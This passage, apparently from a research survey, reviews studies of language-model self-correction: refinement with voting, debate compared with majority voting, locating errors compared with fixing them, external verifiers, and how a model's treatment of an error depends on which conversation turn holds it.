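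*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated reviews with voting. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, then spends four rounds continuing or rewriting each one, criticising it and correcting it. The method then takes the most common final answer. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a vote over eight unrevised solutions and 58.0% with this method. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 79.0% to 81.6%.

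Most of the small model's gain came from repeated attempts at the problem, which accounted for about 26 points, while explicit criticism accounted for about 2. When the researchers removed the criticism step and kept the rewriting and correcting, the model still scored 55.6%.

More rounds did not reliably raise accuracy. On a set of AMC competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight solutions scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% after two, three, four and five rounds. Ministral-8B scored 45.0%, 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0%. These scores are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests the set had about 40 problems, so a difference of one or two problems means little.

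### Voting with the same number of answers

Huang and colleagues also compared debate with a majority vote over the same number of fresh answers. In a debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Earlier work had compared debate with a vote over three answers, which is unfair because the debate produces three more in every round. The scores on the full GSM8K test set were:

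| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%, so debate helped, but voting helped more. The second round of debate did not improve accuracy, while adding three more independent answers to the vote raised it by almost three points. The comparison even favours debate somewhat, since a copy that reads the others' answers processes more text than one that starts afresh. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works mainly as another way of reaching agreement among several answers.

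Bilal and colleagues' method has not passed this test. Generating eight solutions and running four rounds of three steps on each requires 104 generated texts, thirteen times as many as a vote over eight solutions. The researchers state that their main comparison matches the number of starting solutions, not the total computation.

They argue in their defence that further votes would add little, because new solutions tend to repeat the same lines of reasoning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, increasing the number of solutions from 2 to 32 raised the average number of distinct approaches only from about 1.2 to 2.5. The argument is reasonable, but if the right answer is already the most likely one, more samples can make it win the vote more often, even without any new approach. A vote over about a hundred solutions would show whether further votes help these models.

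## Finding an error compared with fixing it

A model that reviews a wrong answer and leaves it wrong may have failed to detect the error, locate it or fix it. The remedy depends on which step failed. For example, a better verifier does little for a model that already detects its errors but can't fix them. Li (2026) tried to measure the three abilities separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* and reported that the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its own errors.

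### Three abilities measured separately

Li selected 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and gave them to DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-3-Haiku at temperature zero. The paper gives no dated versions, so the exact models are uncertain. Each model then received its own wrong solutions in four separate tests. In the first, it judged each solution correct or incorrect. In the second, it checked each step and corrected any errors. In the third, it corrected the solution with a hint about where the error was, based on a step the model itself had picked out. In the fourth, it went through up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

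| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 470 of 500 (94.0%) | 332 of 500 (66.4%) | 352 of 500 (70.4%) |
| Errors noticed | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 137 of 168 (81.5%) | 15 of 148 (10.1%) |
| Corrected without a hint | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 43 of 148 (29.1%) |
| Corrected with its own hint | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 26 of 168 (15.5%) | 19 of 148 (12.8%) |
| Corrected within three rounds | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 114 of 168 (67.9%) | 90 of 148 (60.8%) |

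Claude corrected 43 errors, almost three times as many as it noticed, so at least 28 of its corrections were to solutions it had approved in the verdict test. Li concludes that noticing and correcting errors are largely independent abilities.

The wording of the instructions may explain much of this. For the verdict, the model is told to answer first and explain afterwards, so a model without hidden reasoning has to decide before it has worked through the problem. For the correction, the model is told to check every step carefully, so it can solve the problem again and reach the right answer without ever judging the old one wrong.

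The noticing rates also don't show how often the models call right answers incorrect, because Li tested only wrong ones. A model that called every solution incorrect would score 100%, so GPT-3.5's 81.5% could mean that it is good at spotting errors or that it tends to call solutions incorrect whether or not they are.

For the same reason, the corruption rates are unknown. This matters most for DeepSeek, which corrected five wrong answers. Making five of its 470 right answers wrong, about 1%, would have cancelled that gain. GPT-3.5 would have had to make almost 14% of its right answers wrong to cancel its gain.

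### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

DeepSeek, the strongest model, corrected only 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%), a result Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox". With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. Those two together corrected 28% of their errors. A model with that underlying rate would correct five or fewer out of 30 about 12% of the time, so chance could easily explain the difference.

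In the three-round results, DeepSeek's interval (8% to 39%) is far below those of GPT-3.5 (60% to 75%) and Claude (53% to 69%), so chance does not explain the difference. But the models were working on different errors. DeepSeek was revising its answers to the 30 problems that were hardest for it. GPT-3.5 had 168 errors, at least 138 of them on problems that DeepSeek had solved at the first attempt. If GPT-3.5 makes an error on a problem it can usually solve, a second attempt will often correct it.

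Li's own explanation is similar. Under the "error depth hypothesis", stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more calculation errors. In Li's data, calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is thin. Each model classified its own errors, and DeepSeek's percentages can't come from all 30 of its errors (they fit a total of 9, 18 or 27). Calculation errors also made up only 37% of Claude's errors, yet Claude corrected slightly more of its errors than GPT-3.5 did.

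In another experiment, the stronger models did better. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, used multiple-choice questions in which a model sees an answer to a mathematical problem and picks the reasoning that leads to it. When the models reviewed their choices, they changed wrong ones 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they did notice errors, but their accuracy stayed almost the same.

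To test only whether models could fix errors, the researchers then told each model whether its choice was right or wrong. Huang and colleagues had done something similar by having models review only their wrong answers.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong choices corrected once told |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 16.8% |
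| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 17.1% |

A random guess among the three remaining options would correct 33.3% of the errors. Only the top two models beat that. Llama and Mistral did about half as well as guessing, so they must often have kept the rejected choice or picked another wrong one. The models also had different sets of errors to correct, and DeepSeek-R1 had only about 37. Still, if stronger models' errors were generally harder to correct, the ranking should have been reversed.

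### True locations and a model's own guesses

In Li's experiment, hints from each model's own search for the error lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate by 11 points and Claude's by 16. The paper says hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight. The drops seem to conflict with *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, which found that models benefit from being given the error's location.

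That experiment used 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each solution, except in the bracket-matching puzzles, where a program did so. PaLM 2 then revised its solutions by "backtracking". It kept only the steps before the mistake, wrote up to eight new versions of the faulty step at a higher temperature, used one that differed from the original, and continued from there. Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, explains that the aim is to find an alternative to the original step because that step is known to lead to a wrong result.

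As a control, the researchers also backtracked from randomly chosen steps. The table gives the correction rate *c* and the corruption rate *g*, in percent.

| Puzzle | *c*, true location | *c*, random location | *g*, true location | *g*, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
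| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Giving the model the true location of the error, rather than a random one, raised the correction rate by 7 to 24 percentage points. But more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every type of puzzle, so "can correct them" overstates the result. By the break-even formula, backtracking on word sorting would lower accuracy if more than about 68% of the answers were initially right, even with the true locations.

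Both findings can hold, for three reasons. First, Li's hints were probably often wrong. Li did not measure their accuracy, but on the five puzzles GPT-3.5 located the error correctly in at most 15% of the solutions, whichever of three methods the researchers used to prompt it. When the researchers simulated locators of varying accuracy, backtracking helped more than it hurt on most puzzles only once the locator was right 60% to 70% of the time.

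The experiments also handled the old solution differently. Backtracking deletes everything from the marked step onwards, so a mark placed too early still removes the mistake. Li's models saw the whole solution with one step singled out. A wrong hint directed the model to a correct step and away from the real error.

The two papers use different baselines. Li compares correction using a hint with correction where the model is free to check every step. The backtracking table shows changes from the original answers. By that standard, even backtracking from random locations corrects some errors, and GPT-3.5's 15.5% with its own hints would also count as a gain.

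In two other studies, models received the wrong solution with its errors correctly marked. In *MMErroR* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, showing a model some faulty reasoning barely changed its accuracy. Marking the faulty step raised accuracy modestly in every model, and naming the type of error raised it most. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong. Highlighting the words that a trained detector flagged worked almost as well as highlighting the true errors. Marking errors can therefore help even when the wrong solution isn't deleted, which suggests that inaccurate hints caused most of the harm in Li's experiment.

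### Locating errors since 2023

GPT-4, the best model in the backtracking paper, located 52.9% of the mistakes correctly, where "no mistake" counted as the right answer for a sound solution. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave the same solutions to newer models. The table shows the percentage located correctly.

| Model | Brackets | Deduction | Arithmetic | Objects | Words |
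|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, non-reasoning | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

The two Qwen3 models are the same size, so the large differences between them on three of the puzzles come from training. The table understates what GPT-4 could do, because its GPT-4 results come from asking the model about the whole solution at once. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step in turn, it located 90.7% of the mistakes in the object puzzles, close to the score of o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI.

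Von Recum and colleagues also inserted a wrong step into reasoning models' own work and let them continue. When the wrong step was a tenth of the way through a mathematical solution, a 14-billion-parameter model still reached the right answer in most of its attempts on 98.8% of problems, compared with 81.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. But the models did not make these errors themselves, and every model had already solved the problems.

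Locating errors is still difficult in longer work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) had six recent models look for the mistake in records of tasks that AI agents had failed. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of cases and came within three steps in 48.7%. This may be partly because an early mistake makes later steps wrong too. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged 81.6% of agents' steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

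A model may detect that an answer is wrong without locating the error in the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested the effect of giving models the correct answer before they checked flawed solutions. The share of solutions in which they found no error fell from 38.3% to 16.5%. The share in which they found the exact first error rose less, from 26.1% to 37.9%, while the share in which they flagged a later step rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models still struggled to locate errors in students' work when given a full reference solution for comparison. A corrected version of the student's own solution helped much more, perhaps because the error is then where the two versions first differ.

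The ability to notice an error and the ability to locate it can also improve separately. *Solver to System* (2026) asked models to find which of several descriptions of a scientific simulation disagreed with the others. Newer Qwen models were better than older ones of similar size at identifying the faulty description once they had noticed a disagreement, but they raised no fewer false alarms.

### Self-critique compared with a sound verifier

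If a model's own verdicts are unreliable, a program that is always right can check the answers instead. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) compared these two ways of checking on puzzles whose solutions a program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised.

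The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-4 (version 0613) solved, out of 100 of each kind. GPT-4 could revise its answer for up to 15 rounds, and either GPT-4 or the program decided when to stop. The program's feedback gave only whether the answer was correct, the first error, or all the errors. In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the original question repeatedly, up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer.

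| Puzzle | One answer | Self-critique | Program: verdict only | Program: first error | Program: all errors | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The graph colouring results show why the rate at which a model rejects wrong answers should be reported with the rate at which it rejects right ones. As a verifier, GPT-4 rejected 357 of 382 wrong colourings (93.5%), which is excellent by Li's measure, but it also rejected 113 of 118 right ones (95.8%). Its verdicts therefore barely distinguished right colourings from wrong ones, and in the full system it discarded good colourings and ended with worse ones. In Blocksworld, it rejected 81% of wrong plans and only 15% of right ones, and self-critique raised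 the score by 15 points.

GPT-4's verdicts did not always follow from its own working. Given a set of correct Game of 24 expressions, it calculated a value of 24 for 81.6% but labelled only 79.1% correct. Its comments on graph colourings often mentioned connections that did not exist.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from a sound verifier comes from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a right one. The results support this for three of the puzzles, where fresh answers did about as well as revisions, or somewhat worse in the Game of 24. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh answers reached only 72%. GPT-4 could use an accurate comment to repair a plan in that puzzle.

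A program can also check a solution while the model is still writing it. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a checker sends the model back a few words when it detects an error. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The checker can't detect errors in ordinary prose, so the method only works on steps that a program can test.

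### Exact feedback over eight revisions

When a program finds every error, the model only has to fix them. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models under this condition on three kinds of writing task. In the first, a text had to have an exact number of words and keep certain phrases. The second, lexical tasks, required particular words, often in particular places. The third, compositional tasks, combined a required number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, with details such as how many words to add or remove. The models had eight revisions.

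GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on at least 98.8% of the cases of every kind, while the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, averaged 17.4%. The process stopped at the first success, so it could not spoil a right answer, and the published scores convert directly into correction rates:

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6% | 10% | 16% |
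| Qwen3 8B | 8% | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14% | 21% | 51% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 21% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 26% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 32% | 69% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models corrected more, apart from a tie on the lexical tasks. The exact-length column is the fairest comparison because fewer than 4% of these models' first drafts succeeded, so all the models had to revise almost the same set of cases. This avoids the problem of unequal errors in Li's experiment.

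Size matters much less when comparing models from different families. Llama 3.1 8B corrected far more texts of the wrong length than Qwen3 32B did. To check whether this difference depended on the first drafts, Jiang and colleagues had different models revise the same ones. Llama corrected 84.6% of Qwen3 14B's drafts, while Qwen3 14B corrected 15.8% of them. Llama corrected 76.2% of its own drafts and a higher share of each of the three other models' drafts.

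The failures show that knowing the error is not enough to fix it. Some models barely responded to the feedback. Qwen3 30B-A3B made a median change of zero for requests ranging from removing 10 words to adding 20. In 79% to 90% of failed attempts, depending on the task, at least one draft exactly repeated an earlier one.

Removing the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation often changed whether a model kept repeating itself, but usually had much less effect on whether the model finished the task. In exact-length attempts that had begun to repeat, the removal raised the share in which the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for Zhipu's GLM-4 9B, but raised final success by only 11 and 5 points, respectively. For three other models on the lexical and compositional tasks, the change in the share of new drafts ranged from a fall of 61 points to a rise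 of 36.

These tasks test a narrow kind of repair. A model may recognize that a text is seven words too long and still be poor at counting words as it writes. The low rates for exact length are therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would repair an argument.

### Evidence that contains the answer

Outside information can also include the answer itself. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether models abandon a mistake when given the right answer. They collected questions that each of four models had answered wrongly from memory, then asked the questions again with passages that contained the right answer. In some conditions, the conversation also included the model's old wrong answer, either as a confident earlier reply or as a claim by a user who was certain of it and wanted confirmation.

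The model had originally got every question wrong, so its accuracy in this test is a correction rate.

| Model | No wrong answer shown | Confident earlier reply | User insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the models corrected more than 90% of their errors even when the conversation included their old answer as a confident earlier reply. These rates are far higher than those in Li's experiment, but the task was easier because the models had to find an answer in a text rather than work one out.

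Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, is similar in size to Qwen3.5 but was much more likely to return to its old answer. When the user insisted, it did so for 43% of the questions it had answered correctly when given the same passages without the wrong answer. gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy mainly by refusing to answer. Of the 67 correct answers it lost when the user insisted, 34 became refusals and 19 became the old wrong answer.

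Pagadala and colleagues then had Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for the evidence themselves, on about 25 questions each. Even when a page with the answer was at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of attempts. Placing the decisive passage directly in the conversation worked better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage.

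In 19 of 51 attempts, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer, even though it was given the decisive passage at the start. Without search tools, it had answered 89% of the same questions correctly from the same passages. When it gave a readable answer in the search test, it was right 21 times out of 26. Most of its failures in that test came from not stopping to answer, which better error detection would not solve.

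## The same error presented as the model's own or as someone else's

A model that doesn't correct its own wrong answer may lack the knowledge to recognize the mistake, or it may check its own text less critically than text from others. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by putting the same error in a user's message and in the model's own reply. If a model corrects the error only in the user's message, it evidently has the knowledge, and something else stops it from correcting its own reply.

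### One error in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each turn begins and whose it is. Experimenters who control this text can write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. In Tsui's simplest example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's reply already contains the answer 3. The model ends its turn without correcting it. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model points out the mistake in a new reply. The user doesn't ask the model to check anything in either version.

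Tsui used three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. The second has 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake that leads to a wrong final answer. The third has 448 wrong solutions from PRM800K, a collection of a language model's maths solutions. Those errors are natural, but the tested models did not make them.

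Fourteen open non-reasoning models continued each text at temperature zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether they reached the right answer. Tsui defines the gap between the two versions, which he calls the "Self-Correction Blind Spot", as

gap = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Every item starts with an error, so both accuracies are correction rates. On the GSM8K errors, the models corrected an average of 18.3% when the error was in their own turn and 88.1% when it was in the user's, a gap of 1 − 0.183/0.881 = 0.79, or 79%. The gap would be zero if the position of the error made no difference, and 100% if the models corrected nothing in their own turn. The table applies this formula to the average accuracies.

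| Errors | Model's turn | User's turn | Gap | Model's turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 45% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K | 20.0% | 62.0% | 68% | 50.4% |

Tsui reports an average gap of 64.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%), two closed models whose developer lets experimenters write the start of a reply, had smaller but still large gaps.

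Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps, as the results on the PRM800K errors show:

| Model | Model's turn | User's turn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.1% | 57.6% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.4% | 61.2% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.4% | 70.5% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.3% | 75.4% | 89% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 78.6% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 18.1% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6% | 35.9% | 32% |

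Within both Qwen families, the larger models corrected slightly more errors in the user's turn, but the gap did not consistently rise or fall with size. The table also shows a weakness of the formula. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same gap, although the difference between the two positions is 67 percentage points for one and 16 for the other.

Moving the error from the model's turn to the user's changes both whose error it appears to be and whether the model has to begin a new reply. In the model's turn, the error can come at the end of what looks like a finished answer, so the model may stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these two effects and therefore limits the claim to the text's role in the conversation. The claim doesn't extend to authorship, since the tested models wrote none of the wrong answers.

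### Adding "Wait"

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn, which reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. On the GSM8K errors, "Wait" raised the correction rate from 18.3% to 79.6%, "But" to 61.1%, and "However" to 60.2%.

The text was still in the model's own turn, so these models can correct errors there once something makes them continue and check again. On the trivial questions, they did better with "Wait" than with the error in the user's turn. Llama 3.3 70B also did better with "Wait" on the PRM800K errors, correcting 46.0% of them, compared with 35.9% in the user's turn. Accuracy in the user's turn is therefore not an upper limit on what a model can correct.

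Adding "Wait" to every answer would be premature. Tsui's items all contain wrong answers, so the experiment gives no corruption rate, and "Wait" could spoil right answers, as the instruction to "find problems" did. Even at the 79.6% correction rate on the GSM8K errors, a model that starts with 95% of its answers right would lose accuracy if "Wait" spoiled more than about 4% of those right answers.

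Reasoning models had small gaps, and some had negative ones, meaning that they corrected more errors in their own turn. Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning, which allows a close comparison. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7% of errors in its own turn without reasoning, 86.8% with "Wait" and 84.3% with reasoning. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 4.5%, 79.3% and 89.4%. Some reasoning models generate "Wait" themselves. QwQ-32B, another model from Qwen's developer, began 72.5% of its continuations on the GSM8K errors with it.

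### Training on texts that contain corrections

Tsui thinks this happens because non-reasoning models learn from polished example replies, in which nobody makes a mistake and then corrects it. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in this kind of training data. In five ordinary datasets, the median example had none, and 95% of examples had at most one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning texts are much longer, which accounts for some of the difference, but a median of zero suggests that the ordinary examples rarely show a correction.

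To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for two epochs on 5,306 texts from one of the reasoning datasets. The average gap fell by 76.0%.

| Errors | Model's turn, before | Model's turn, after | User's turn, before | User's turn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| PRM800K | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

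The model learned to correct more errors in its own turn. But on two of the three sets it got worse at correcting the user's errors, which also narrows the gap. On the GSM8K errors, the gap fell from 97% to 35%. If accuracy in the user's turn had stayed at 65.2%, the gap would have fallen only to 44%.

More than 98% of the training texts were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than the facts it needed for these problems. Tsui attributes much of the improvement, but not all, to the corrections in the texts. Two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on about 600,000 reasoning texts had gaps 84.1% smaller on average than the models they came from. A later section covers reinforcement learning, another way to train correction.

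Tsui also looked for the effect of the turn inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which represent each piece of text as a long list of numbers. He recorded these numbers at the last word of each error, both in the model's own turn and in the user's, and calculated the average difference. He then shifted the numbers by this difference while the model processed an error in its own turn, to mimic moving the error into the user's turn. A strong shift raised Llama's correction rate on the GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%.

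This is good evidence that the models' internal record of the turn affects whether they correct an error. But it is only part of the cause, because Llama corrected 65.2% when the error really was in the user's turn. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the numbers in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

### Errors the models had made themselves

The 64.5% figure describes errors that somebody else placed in the model's turn. Tsui also collected natural errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in the user's turn. Because the sample included only errors the models had failed to correct in their own turn, the formula gives a gap of 100% regardless of how many they corrected in the user's turn. The share they corrected in the user's turn is therefore more informative than the gap.

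| Model | Type of problem | Own errors | Corrected in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 274 | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 138 | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Facts (RewardBench 2) | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts (RewardBench 2) | 130 | 10.8% |

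When their own errors were presented as someone else's, the models still left about nine out of ten uncorrected. Llama 3.1 8B had corrected 65.2% of the injected GSM8K errors when they were presented the same way. Part of this difference comes from harder problems. Without the two most difficult sources in ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with marked errors, the three models corrected between 10.5% and 12.5%. Most of the difference is probably because the models made these errors themselves, and a model often lacks the knowledge to correct its own mistakes.

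Tsui calls the 4.3% to 10.8% a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. Even those figures may overstate the effect of presentation, because a model that writes a new reply gets another attempt at the problem, and the experiment has no control in which the model simply solves the problem again. For the small models in the table, lack of knowledge or ability looks like a much bigger obstacle than the position of the text, though larger models might recognise more of their own errors.

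### Naming the error without improving the answer

Tsui's models were free to ignore the error, but in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models to look for it. They used AI agents that solve a task in steps and keep their reasoning in blocks marked as thoughts. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as a new thought in otherwise correct reasoning, and kept only tasks on which the agent continued for two turns without correcting the claim. They then told the agent to check its reasoning and to identify and correct any wrong intermediate result before giving the final answer.

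In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the agent's thought. In the other conditions, the researchers also put an identical copy in a user's message (with or without "Wait" in front), in the output of a calculator tool, or in a block labelled as the agent's memory. A fixed judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, decided whether each reply explicitly said that the claim was wrong. The table gives the percentage of replies that did, with 30 tasks per row. It omits the version with "Wait".

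| Model and task | Thought only | Copy in user's message | Copy in tool output | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 83.3 |
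| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |

In ten of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one form of relabelling gave a statistically significant increase. Nine remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The largest increase in each of the ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. These figures overstate what a single fixed label would achieve on ordinary work, because each is the best of four versions and the tasks were chosen because the agent had missed the error. But most of the increases are far too large for this selection to fully explain.

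A second copy of the claim could also help simply by drawing attention to the error. To check this, Chen and colleagues put the extra copy in another thought. Qwen2.5-72B then named the error in 23.3% of arithmetic tasks, compared with 16.7% without a copy and 70.0% with a copy in memory, so drawing attention to the error explains little of the improvement. Two warnings that the model's thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate, to 3.3% and 0%.

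Other controls make it less certain that the role explains the effect. A copy in plain brackets or neutral tags, with no role attached, raised Qwen's rate to between 33.3% and 40.0%, almost as high as a copy in a user's message. When the researchers kept the memory block's role but replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense word, the rate fell from 70.0% to 30.0%. For this model, much of the benefit came from the label's wording. Chen and colleagues did not test how often agents reject a true claim when someone relabels it.

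The researchers also checked the final answers of the two 70B-class models on arithmetic:

| Model | Where the claim appeared | Named the error | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Thought only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Copy in memory | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Thought only | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Copy in tool output | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Copy in memory | 86.7% | 56.7% |

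When the wrong claim was in their own thoughts, the models already reached the right answer in most tasks, recalculating the value without saying that the earlier one was wrong. The four kinds of copy changed the share of right answers by between −13 and +17 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. With only 30 tasks, a real gain or loss of ten points could easily go unnoticed. Relabelling makes agents report errors more often, which is useful to someone who reads their logs, but the experiment does not show that it makes them correct more errors.

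These results also suggest that a plain request to check removes much of the problem Tsui found, even when the error stays in the model's own turn. In Tsui's test, Llama 3.3 70B corrected only 27.5% of the GSM8K errors in its own turn when nobody asked it to check. In Chen and colleagues' baseline, on similar arithmetic, it gave the right answer in 70.0% of tasks after an instruction to audit its reasoning. The tasks differ, though, and the clean reasoning around the false claim in the second case made the right answer easier to recover.

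### Telling a model that it wrote the answer

Moving an error to another turn changes more than its apparent author. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) changed only the line of the prompt that attributed an answer to the model itself, another assistant or nobody in particular. Across 40 versions of various models, the same answer scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was attributed to the model itself than when it was attributed to another model.

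This small preference did not carry over to correction. In the matched comparison, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, with more than 1,000 replies under each label. The label did not produce anything like Tsui's gap. But the errors were too easy for any difference to appear, so the test can't rule out an effect on harder ones.

### Accepting a fix to one's own draft

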